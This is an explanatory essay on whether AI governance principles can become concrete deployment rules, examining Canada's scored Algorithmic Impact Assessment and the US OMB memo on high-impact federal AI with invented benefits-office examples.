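# Can AI governance principles be turned into rules for deployment decisions?

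## What the principles say and what a deployment rule needs

AI governance principles are short public statements that AI should be transparent, safe and fair, that humans should oversee it, and that someone should be accountable for it. Governments, companies and professional bodies began issuing them in large numbers in the late 2010s. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a count of at least 84 initiatives that had done so by 2019. Each principle states a general aim and leaves open what to do in a given case. An institution that adopts these principles must still decide whether to use a particular system, use it with conditions, or reject it. A deployment rule is an explicit test that takes the facts of one case and returns one of those three answers. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether the principles can be turned into such a rule,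 and about how much of their meaning would be lost.

In an invented example, a vendor offers a city's benefits office a tool that scores each application for how likely it is to contain an error or a false statement. The office receives 10,000 applications a year and has the staff to investigate 500. Investigators now pick the files themselves; with the tool, they would start at the top of its ranking. The office tests the tool on last year's applications, which auditors have since checked in full. Of the tool's top 500, 200 contain real errors, compared with 150 of the 500 that the investigators chose. Using the tool would therefore reduce the number of people investigated despite having done nothing wrong from 350 to 300. However, the investigators chose about 3.7 percent of correct applications both from people born abroad and from everyone else, while the tool wrongly flags 5 percent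 of correct applications from people born abroad and 2.7 percent of those from everyone else. The office must decide whether to approve the tool.

### Five principles and one tool

Two international texts have the widest standing. The OECD's 38 mostly wealthy member countries last revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2024. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. UNESCO (2023) summarises it as ten principles. Both texts cover transparency, human oversight, safety, equity and accountability, though their headings differ.

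On transparency, the OECD wants people to understand in general what a system can do, to know when they are dealing with one, and to have enough information to challenge an output that harms them. It asks for a plain account of the data and logic behind a decision only "where feasible and useful". UNESCO accepts that openness can conflict with privacy, safety and security. The benefits office could describe the tool on its website and mention it in its letters, but it would rather not publish the factors behind the score because applicants might tailor their forms to them. Both texts could be used to defend that choice or to object to it.

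Human oversight has its own heading in UNESCO's list, where states are to ensure that AI does not displace ultimate human responsibility. In the OECD text, it is one of several safeguards under human rights and democratic values, to be provided "in a manner appropriate to the context". In the benefits office, an investigator would open every flagged file. Neither text specifies whether this counts as oversight if she has fifteen minutes for each file and sees a score of 94 at the top of the page.

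The OECD considers a system safe if it works appropriately in normal use and foreseeable misuse and poses no "unreasonable" risk. A family whose payments stop for six weeks during a mistaken investigation suffers a real harm, though the tool would cause fewer such investigations than the present method does. Equity is even harder to turn into a rule. The OECD lists non-discrimination, equality and social justice among the values to respect, and UNESCO asks for fairness and benefits that reach everyone. UNESCO gives the example of a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that was right for 73 percent of lighter-skinned people and 60.5 percent of darker-skinned people. UNESCO presents this as bias, which seems right, but doesn't specify how small the gap would have to be to be acceptable.

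Accountability is the easiest principle for the office to accept. The OECD wants the people who run a system to answer for it according to their role, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks throughout its life. UNESCO adds audits and impact assessments. An impact assessment is a structured written review, done before a system is used, of how it could affect people. The office can name a manager, keep logs and commission a review even for a tool it ought to refuse.

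So one official approves because fewer innocent people face an investigation, the office finds more errors, applicants get a notice, and a person reads every file. A second official refuses because the city would knowingly raise the chance of a wrongful investigation for people born abroad from 3.7 to 5 percent. Neither official has rejected or misread any of the five principles.

UNESCO concedes in its summary that there is "still a long way to go" before governments have resources they can act on, and it has since built a tool for individual systems, the *Ethical Impact Assessment*. Its stated goals are to check whether a given algorithm fits the Recommendation and to make information about the algorithm public. According to Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, the assessment opens with questions about a project's purpose and team, and about whether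 to automate the task at all, and then goes through the principles. UNESCO piloted it with public and private institutions in Latin America. Asking whether to automate at all is useful, since an office approached by a vendor may never consider it. But the two officials could fill in the same form, agree on every fact in it, and still disagree about whether to deploy the system.

### Approving a system and acting on an output

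Writers on AI governance use "case-level decision" for two different things. One is system approval, the decision whether an AI system may be used in a particular place for a particular purpose, such as whether an office may use a certain tool to rank applications. The other is an output-level decision, which concerns a single result, such as whether the office may act on an applicant's score before anyone has read the file.

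Approving a system and relying on one of its scores need different evidence. For approval, the office can look at averages over thousands of past applications. Those averages are of little help with an applicant whose circumstances are unlike anything in the test data. In that case the office needs to know how far to trust the individual score, and the tool's own confidence is a poor guide if nobody has checked it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds a formal model that separates what the AI recommends from how much authority the recommendation should get. In the model, trust should depend mainly on outside validation and the risk involved, and less on the confidence a system reports about itself.

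Output-level rules can be concrete. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) describes one for moderating online communities. It automates decisions only in communities with at least 25 decisions to judge by, a score of at least 0.90 for the validity of the system's reasoning, and a score of at most 0.15 for the ambiguity of the policy. Human reviewers handle decisions everywhere else. In a simulation on 270 communities and 109,186 decisions, raising the reasoning requirement from 0.85 to 0.90 excluded no further communities, because the ambiguity limit was already keeping them out. A better model would not solve that problem, since it would have to apply the same unclear policy.

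An institution can also get one level right and the other wrong. The benefits office might approve the tool on good evidence and then use its scores to suspend payments automatically, a use the trial did not cover.

### The parts of a deployment rule

To turn the five principles into a rule, the office would have to supply things that neither international text contains. It needs something to measure under each principle. It needs a threshold, the value at which the answer changes, and it has to decide what evidence will count. An invented draft might look like this:

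| Principle | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Flagged applicants who receive a notice with the main reasons | All | Sample notices and sending log |
| Human oversight | Wrong flags, planted on purpose, that investigators catch | At least 80 percent | Blind trial with the office's own staff |
| Safety | Payments stopped before anyone has read the file | None | Log from a three-month pilot |
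| Equity | Wrongful-flag rate for people born abroad, divided by the rate for everyone else | At most 1.25 | Test on last year's applications |
| Accountability | Complaints that the named manager answers within 14 days | At least 95 percent | Complaints log from the pilot |

The tool fails the equity test, since 5 divided by 2.7 is about 1.85. Whether the office refuses it depends on how the rule combines the tests. Under a non-compensatory rule, failing any one test is enough for refusal, while a compensatory rule lets a good result on one test make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the tool scores 9, 8, 10, 3 and 9 out of ten on the five tests. It passes if approval requires an average of 7, because its average is 7.8, but fails if approval requires at least 6 on every test. The evidence and the principles are the same in both cases. An office that chooses the average has decided,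 perhaps without saying so, that good record-keeping can make up for unequal treatment.

The last part of a deployment rule is someone with the power to refuse the tool when its sponsors want it, and someone who can grant a waiver, meaning formal permission to use a system that does not meet a stated requirement. Waivers allow people to correct the rule when it produces a foolish answer, as it sometimes will, but they must be hard enough to get that the thresholds remain binding.

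Health care has worked on this longer than most fields, yet much of its guidance still lacks these parts. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) observe that ethical frameworks generally lack benchmarks, and that governance frameworks must allocate authority and set requirements an auditor can check. Of the 19 governance frameworks they reviewed, 17 scored three or less on a seven-point scale for implementability, which covers feasibility, resources and likely barriers. A low score suggests that a hospital using the framework had to work out most of the practical detail itself. It does not prove that the hospital failed, because the scale rates only the written framework.

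### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a version of this problem as the choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive above 50" is a rule, and "do not drive dangerously" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while whoever judges the case settles the content of a standard afterwards.

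Rules typically take more effort to create than standards, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards take more effort to use, both for the people trying to comply and for the official who must decide. As an invented example, say a rule takes 400 hours to write and 10 hours to apply to each tool, while a standard takes 40 hours to write and 50 to apply. At nine tools, each takes 490 hours in total, and beyond that the rule takes less time. A city that looks at two tools a year might sensibly stay with the standard for some time, while a national government with hundreds of systems would want the rule almost at once.

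Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. A vendor who knows about the 1.25 limit can test for it before offering the tool, while a vendor told to be "fair" learns what that meant only when the office rejects the tool. But rules wrongly prohibit some cases and wrongly permit others. Under the 1.25 limit, the office would refuse a tool that wrongly flags 0.2 percent of one group and 0.1 percent of another, though it would harm hardly anyone.

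Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, a distinction that debates about AI often blur. A rule can include many special cases, and a standard can list many factors to weigh. The objection that rules are too blunt for AI is therefore mostly an objection to simple rules. The usual remedy is to add exceptions, though a more detailed rule costs more to draft. *Ethics as a service* (2021) reports that nearly all practical tools for AI ethics were either so flexible that a company could claim to be ethical without changing anything, or too strict to respond to context.

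The OECD and UNESCO principles resemble legal standards, but no court issues binding rulings on what they mean. When a statute forbids dangerous driving, a court eventually decides what counts as dangerous, and its ruling is binding. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, although governments are expected to do their best to follow them, and nobody has the job of ruling whether a 1.85 ratio counts as "fairness" in the OECD's sense.

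### Who should supply the missing parts

One camp thinks principles can be turned into deployment rules mainly through measurement. Engineers already ground aircraft and halt reactors based on measured values, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes to license high-risk AI in the same way, with a minimum score on each of five dimensions. This approach is attractive because the vendor, the office and the applicant can all check the result. But somebody still has to choose the measures and the minimum scores, and an office may end up measuring what is easy to measure.

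Others rely on required procedure: an assessment, a consultation, a sign-off, and a record of each. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, takes this approach. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) more or less takes it too, proposing that an independent ethics board, drawn from several interested groups, interpret the principles for military AI into criteria in three steps. Procedure can be adapted to almost any system and forces somebody to examine it, but people can complete every step and still make a bad decision.

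A different tradition, from medicine, relies on judgement and precedent. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes its two steps. Specification works out what a principle means in a particular case. For example, fairness in benefit checks might mean that no group should bear more wrongful investigations than another. Balancing weighs that principle against others when they conflict. Decided cases then guide later ones, much as in a court. This approach handles new situations well, but it needs decided cases and people trained to reason from them, and the AI field has too few of both.

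The last answer is that experts cannot turn principles into rules on their own, because the choice is political. Deciding whether to catch 50 more errors if that means wrongly investigating more immigrants requires weighing some people's interests against others', and technical skill gives no one special authority to do that. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on planning theory, where writers have long denied that there is a single public interest for an expert to find. The paper proposes judging any AI policy by four questions: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the result. It also distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that directive states that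 it creates no enforceable right, so an applicant who never got a notice could not use it to demand one. The political answer is persuasive about who should choose the 1.25, but less helpful on how an elected council should choose it, or on what happens when the majority is content for the minority to bear the errors.

These answers can be combined, and most real schemes mix them.

### Mittelstadt's argument and the reply to it

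Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, gave the best-known reason to doubt that principles will have much effect. AI ethics had borrowed its form from medical ethics, but he argued that it lacked the conditions that make this form work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient, while AI developers answer to employers and shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of worked-out norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and boards and courts that can end a doctor's career. AI development had little of any of these. Codes without enforcement do not seem to make up for their absence. He cites a study in which the ethics code of a large computing association had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions, and a meta-analysis that found codes affect behaviour only where organisations embed and enforce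 them.

Reasonable people interpret "fairness" in conflicting ways, and a text that everyone signs can hide the conflict until someone applies it. No one can deduce a requirement from a principle alone, because each step from fairness to equal error rates to a ratio of 1.25 involves a new value judgement. Agreement on the principle does not extend to those judgements, so each one needs its own justification.

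The best reply to Mittelstadt is that his argument is about principles alone, while deployment decisions can also be governed by laws and institutions. He allows that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics gave rise to binding regulation with clear duties to users, and he recommends case studies that set precedents and licences for developers of high-risk systems. US states have since passed many more AI laws, with Gaikwad and colleagues citing a rise from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Mittelstadt also focuses on the people who build AI, but the decision to deploy it often falls to institutions that already have much of what he finds missing. A hospital's doctors have professional duties and licensing boards, and a benefits office has a legal mandate. He grants that in the public sector a commitment to the public interest may be implicit in the institution. Even when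 principles don't settle a decision, they can do some good by shaping what staff notice and making them readier to follow later rules.

This seems to avoid the worry about institutions, at least for public bodies and hospitals, but much less so for a private company that deploys what it builds.

For public bodies and hospitals, the reply answers the concern about institutions, but it does so much less well for a private company that deploys the systems it builds.

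A city council that wants a limit of 1.25 still has to justify that number, and citing the OECD's commitment to fairness is not enough. The existence of laws and committees also does not show that they lead to better decisions. *From Algorithm to Policy* (Sabri and Alabdali, 2026), an analysis of 3,780 articles on health AI, reports that studies of how governance works in real clinical settings remain limited.

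## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions

Canada's federal government turns its governance principles into a score. In 2019 the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government spending and administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new systems since April 2020. Before a department puts a system into use, its staff must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns points to their answers. The total places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide.

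The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to any system that makes, or helps an official make, a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. If a federal department ran the benefits office's ranking tool, the directive would apply even if an investigator read every file. It would not apply to a spam filter, or to a chatbot that directs people to government websites. It also excludes national security systems and some large users of automated decisions, including the Canada Revenue Agency. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the NIST risk framework to Canada.

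### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Staff must state, for example, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether the system uses personal information, and how easily anyone could reverse the effects of a decision. Several questions about impact have four possible answers, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The points from all 65 questions make up the raw impact score.

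Another 41 questions cover mitigation and carry up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80 percent of these points (62 or more) gets 15 percent off its raw score; otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Up to 25 percent is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high), and above 75 is Level IV (very high). Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and they publish the second set of results.

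### What each level requires

The Treasury Board last revised the directive in June 2025. The table below follows the draft of that revision in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert; department publishes the review or a summary | Same as Level II | At least two qualified experts; department publishes the review or a summary |
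| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Same, with directions to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | Same, plus individual reasons whenever a client is denied a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
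| Approval | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Same as Level I | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting the department's lawyers and monitoring results. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* was less strict at the lower levels, requiring no notice at Level I and no formal approval below Level III.

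The biggest increase in requirements is between Levels II and III. From Level III upwards, the human involvement row requires a person to make the final decision in every case, whereas the approval row concerns the system as a whole.

### A worked score

Suppose a department wants to use a system that assesses applications for a housing grant, and its answers add up to 90 risk points out of a possible 169. That is 53 percent, which puts the system at Level III. The department also has 62 mitigation points, the minimum needed to take 15 percent off the risk score. The reduction leaves 76.5 risk points, or 45 percent, which lowers the system to Level II.

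At Level II, the system may refuse an application without anyone reading it. An assistant deputy minister can approve the system's use instead of the deputy head, the department's most senior official. Staff need only general training in how to use and explain the system, not the recurring technical training that Level III requires. The notice to applicants does not have to direct them to the published explanation, as it does at Level III. The department must still get one expert review, give reasons for refusals, and analyse how the system might affect different groups.

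There is a reasonable case for the deduction. A department that checks its data, logs its decisions and offers a way to appeal probably runs a safer system than one that does none of this, and the prospect of a lower level gives it a reason to do the work early. The deduction is also small enough that a system with all 169 points would still score 85 percent, well inside Level IV.

However, a department can qualify for the deduction with any 62 of the 77 points, even if it earns none of the 10 points for consultation. Good privacy measures count towards the deduction just as bias testing does, but they don't help an applicant whom the system wrongly turns down. Letting a well-prepared department seek approval from a less senior official seems defensible. Dropping the human decision on the same grounds is much harder to defend, although how much protection is lost depends on how often the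 human decision-makers would catch the system's errors.

Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 moves from Level III to Level II in the same way, and any system with a raw score from 129 to 149 moves from Level IV to Level III, where it no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

### Who chose the weights

The Treasury Board set the questionnaire's weights by judging how significant each question was relative to the others, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Secretariat also drew on consultations with public institutions, academics and civil society. Publishing the weights at least makes them easier to criticise than an official's unstated judgement of what matters.

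The weights have odd consequences. Data can contribute 55 points and impact only 52. A system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would score 31 percent, which is Level II. Adding all 8 points for the type of decision would raise it to 36 percent, still Level II. In practice, a system with such severe effects would also score points in other areas, but it would need at least 27 more to reach Level III. The rule is compensatory in the sense of the earlier benefits example, since a low score for data can offset a high score for impact. A non-compensatory version might put any system with a very high impact on rights at Level III or above, regardless of the department's other answers.

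The questionnaire sets no threshold for fairness. Departments must state whether they have compared the system's performance across groups and whether they found differences. If they found any, they must answer yes or no to whether the difference is justified, and describe it. The two officials in the benefits office would give opposite answers to that question.

### Self-reported and unknown answers

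The official responsible for the programme is also responsible for completing the assessment. This helps because the people building a system know the most about it. The Secretariat advises them to work with lawyers, privacy staff and other specialists. But the people building the system usually want it approved, and they can see that some answers lead to more work.

The published forms give some idea of how departments use this freedom. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the immigration department's assessment of a tool for work permit applications, lists the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A". The 2025 form now requires the name of the responsible assistant deputy minister. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance model includes a question about how the department will confine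 the system to the needs it has identified. The answer begins by stressing that the department follows Treasury Board rules, and a reader learns little about the system from that opening.

Peer reviewers provide the main outside check. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* directs them to consider whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. These are the right checks, but peer review only begins at Level II, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to score at Level I has no reviewer to correct it.

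Staff who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If nobody knows how long the harm from a wrong decision would last, the department gets the same points as if it knew the harm would be brief.

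Suppose the housing grant system's 90 points include 6 for effects that are long-lasting and hard to reverse. A team that hadn't looked into how long the effects last or whether they can be reversed would score 84, which is just under 50 percent, so the system would be at Level II without any mitigation points. Departments would have a reason to find out if they had to choose the highest-scoring option for unknown answers, instead of being rewarded for not looking as they are now.

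The 2025 form relaxes this for some questions. Staff can answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the people the system serves, or whether the data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, but they must then explain why.

### Whether any score leads to refusal

No score on the questionnaire rules out deployment. A department could deploy a system that scored all 169 points if two experts had reviewed it, a person made each final decision, the department met its other duties, and the Treasury Board approved. The Treasury Board could refuse, but neither the directive nor the questionnaire specifies when it should. Of the three answers a deployment rule can return, the score supplies only "use with conditions", and whoever must approve the system decides whether to refuse it.

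That may be a sensible division of labour, since ministers answer to Parliament for such choices. But only Level IV systems go to ministers. At Levels I and II, the official whose programme will use the system decides whether to approve or refuse it, and that official often wanted the system in the first place.

Departments must state on the form whether they considered a non-automated process, what would happen without the system, and whether there are groups it should not apply to. A team that took these questions seriously might well abandon a bad project, though no answer requires it to.

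Departments can also apply for a waiver by identifying the requirement they can't meet and explaining why. Once the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer agree, the request goes to a central review board. The scope guide doesn't list grounds for accepting or rejecting it. If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board may respond with any measure that federal financial law allows, so the outcome is again discretionary.

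### The visitor visa assessment

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) is among the departments with the most experience with the questionnaire. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven assessments the department had published. One covers a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which many visitors need. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that it would use the system for every such application from outside Canada.

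The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer then checks for other grounds for keeping them out and makes the final decision. The system never refuses anyone or recommends refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the published assessment with what applicants wrote online about the visa process.

IRCC answered that the system uses personal information from several sources and that its workings are not difficult to explain. IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can only approve. The overall result was Level II.

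Level II calls for a peer review. The one IRCC published came from the National Research Council, a federal research agency. Its reviewers praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree that sorts cases through a series of simple tests. They also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the portal entry, dates the review to 2018, before the directive existed, and notes that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The review was about four years old when IRCC extended the system to all overseas applicants.

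The assessment also covers bias tests, audit trails and logs of officers' overrides, but Das and colleagues point out that it repeatedly describes many of the underlying documents as not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer. Outsiders often can't see the results of the bias tests that IRCC reported.

IRCC's design protects applicants more than the system's score does. At Level II, the directive would have allowed the system to refuse applicants by itself, but IRCC reserved refusals for officers. It also keeps the system's rules and analysis from those officers to avoid influencing their decisions.

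Das and colleagues studied applicants' experiences by collecting 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and grouping them by topic. Three of the 42 groups, with about 5 percent of the posts, were specifically about these visas. People tried to work out from brief refusal letters what they had done wrong. One wrote that a friend had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds, although he had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. Others who had a job offer or were expecting a child compared waiting times.

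These posts are weak evidence about the system. Reddit users aren't representative of applicants, officers make the refusals, and nobody outside the department can tell how the system sorted a given application. The posts are better evidence of a harm that a low impact rating can hide. A system that never refuses anyone can still leave some people waiting longer than others, and for a parent hoping to arrive before a birth, a late visa may be as bad as a refusal. The 2025 form has a question about the harm to people "wrongfully included or overlooked by the system", which would be a natural place to record these delays, though the department still chooses the answer.

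### The register of 409 systems

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across federal institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. It counts what the entries report and codes how their descriptions present data, uncertainty, staff training and human judgement.

The study found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. About 39 percent were in production and 44 percent were still in development. About 21 percent used personal information, while 24 percent of entries didn't specify what data the system used. The entries often described what a system could do and how much time it would save, but rarely how the department trained staff to interpret its output or recognise its failures. Many didn't mention error, even for tasks such as classification, where some error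 is inevitable.

The researchers worked only from the register's text, so they can't show that departments fail to train people or measure errors. One author did the initial coding and the others refined it through discussion. They didn't formally measure agreement, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

The register doesn't show how many of the 409 systems should have an impact assessment but lack one. Many internal tools fall outside the directive because they play no part in decisions about anyone's rights or interests, and the fields that Das and colleagues list do not include an impact level. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* calls the register an early version, which officials assembled from existing sources such as published assessments, answers to Parliament and access to information requests. A system that a department had never assessed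 or disclosed could therefore be missing from both the assessments and the register.

### How the Treasury Board has revised the tool

The officials who run the questionnaire describe it as a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The government lists three rounds of amendments to the directive. The first, in April 2021, followed feedback from stakeholders. For the second, in April 2023, officials consulted more than 30 groups, then widened the directive's scope and added measures on explanation, bias testing and peer review. They also added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities.

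The June 2025 amendments aimed to increase transparency, strengthen senior officials' accountability, and improve testing and monitoring. The tool now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version, and it gives departments more space to explain their answers. If departments use that space, the change addresses part of the complaint about tick-box assessments.

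Several changes in the November 2024 draft affect self-reporting. Peer reviewers would examine the assessment itself as well as the system. Before putting a system into use, departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the directive. They would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use them to make corrections. These records could eventually show whether a system's level matched the harm it did, which the score alone can't show. The draft also removed the directive's requirement to release custom source code that the government owns.

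Departments are still publishing assessments, including one for study permit extensions that IRCC added to the Open Government Portal in November 2025. The May 2026 version of the Secretariat's guidance still includes the 15 percent deduction and the instruction to give unknown answers the lowest score.

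## The US government's minimum practices for high-impact AI

The US government's best-known guide to AI risk, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, sets no pass mark, whereas Canada gives every system a score. NIST published the framework in January 2023 for any organisation that chooses to use it. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (identify where a system will operate and whom it could affect), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST deliberately left out thresholds because how much risk an organisation can accept depends on its purpose, its sector and the law. Two lenders could therefore follow the framework with equal care and make opposite decisions about the same system.

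### A stress test of the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined whether people at different levels of a lender could put the framework into practice. GPT-5.5, a language model, played four roles: a senior executive of the whole company, an executive in charge of one business line, a middle manager, and the owner of the AI system. Each role dealt with two systems, a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant for the underwriters who assess loan applications. For each system, the role had to respond to three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and underwriters who had come to rely too much on the system. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which a language model scored against a fixed rubric.

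All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, finding work in the framework that someone in that role could do, and identifying who was responsible for what. Their scores differed on authority, where full marks required a warning to reach someone who could change something and the resulting decision to get back to the staff who would carry it out. All 30 responses for the senior executive met this standard, compared with 19 for the line executive, 6 for the middle manager and 3 for the system owner. In a real company, the system owner may well be the first to notice a problem but have no power to pause the system.

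The framework also fitted the loan-scoring model better than the assistant. All 60 responses about the model got full marks for fit, compared with 33 of 60 about the assistant. A scoring model has cut-offs and error rates to check, while much of the assistant's risk comes from how it affects what underwriters notice and write down. Only 22 of the 120 responses described a plausible way to reduce risk, 17 about the model and 5 about the assistant. None of the 20 responses about underwriters' growing reliance on the assistant described one.

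Simons and Broniatowski do not present these results as a prediction of how real staff would behave. The setup almost guarantees the authority result, because a model told it is a senior executive will describe itself ordering a correction. The perfect marks for understanding probably reflect how fluent language models are, and nobody has validated the rubric. The result on fit seems more reliable, since a lender can point to a loan model's cut-off but has nothing equivalent for an assistant's influence on a colleague's judgement. The authority result is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a real organisation, namely that a framework without thresholds does little unless someone who uses it has the authority to stop a system.

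### Which federal systems count as high-impact

Federal agencies must stop using some AI systems that lack required safeguards. This duty currently comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memo issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration and kept many of the same safeguards, though Gaikwad and colleagues point out that it dropped the duties to notify people and let them opt out. It binds agencies but gives the public no rights. It covers only the government's own use of AI, so it is separate from federal review of frontier models. It excludes national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices.

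Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
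- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The memo also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, detecting fraud in government services, and screening candidates for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that decision at any time.

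A lot depends on the phrase "a principal basis", which the memo does not define. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example were a federal agency. Its ranking tool looks for false statements in benefit claims, so it would probably fall into a category presumed to be high-impact. One official could argue that the score is the principal basis for investigating someone, since the tool picks the 500 files. Another could reply that the decision that matters is whether to stop a family's payments, which an investigator makes after reading the file. The memo allows a high-impact finding whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the investigator's involvement does not rule one out. But under the memo, AI can also play a part in such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

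### The seven minimum practices

Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency must follow seven practices. The right-hand column below shows what the memo leaves to the agency.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it must settle for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan for risks; if the vendor withholds the code, test the outputs | What result is good enough |
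| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs, effects on rights and plans for reassessment; get comments from an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system; have an official sign to accept the risk | Which risks are too great to accept |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the system or its use | How much decline calls for action |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the particular system | What operators must be able to do |
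| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe | What a reviewer must check, and for how long |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | When an appeal is appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say | How much weight to give the comments |

The rule is non-compensatory, so an agency cannot make up for a missing impact assessment with excellent training. However, most of the practices require the agency to take steps without requiring the system to achieve a particular result. The benefits office could test its tool, find that it wrongly flags people born abroad more often than others, record the figures in the assessment, and have a manager accept the risk. Unless the gap broke discrimination law, the office could complete every practice and still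 use the tool, though the second official, who wanted to refuse it, would have a thorough record of the decision to object to.

### The deadline, waivers and pilots

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices for their high-impact uses. They had to "safely discontinue" any use that still did not comply. The previous memo had set a deadline of 1 December 2024 and let agencies request extensions, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. The 2025 memo has no extension process, but it allows waivers and pilots.

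A chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a specific system after a written risk assessment. The assessment must show either that the safeguard would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or that it would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. The first ground requires the agency to explain why people would be safer without the safeguard, but the second is looser because the agency itself judges which of its operations are critical. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its reasons. Agencies can set stricter rules, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

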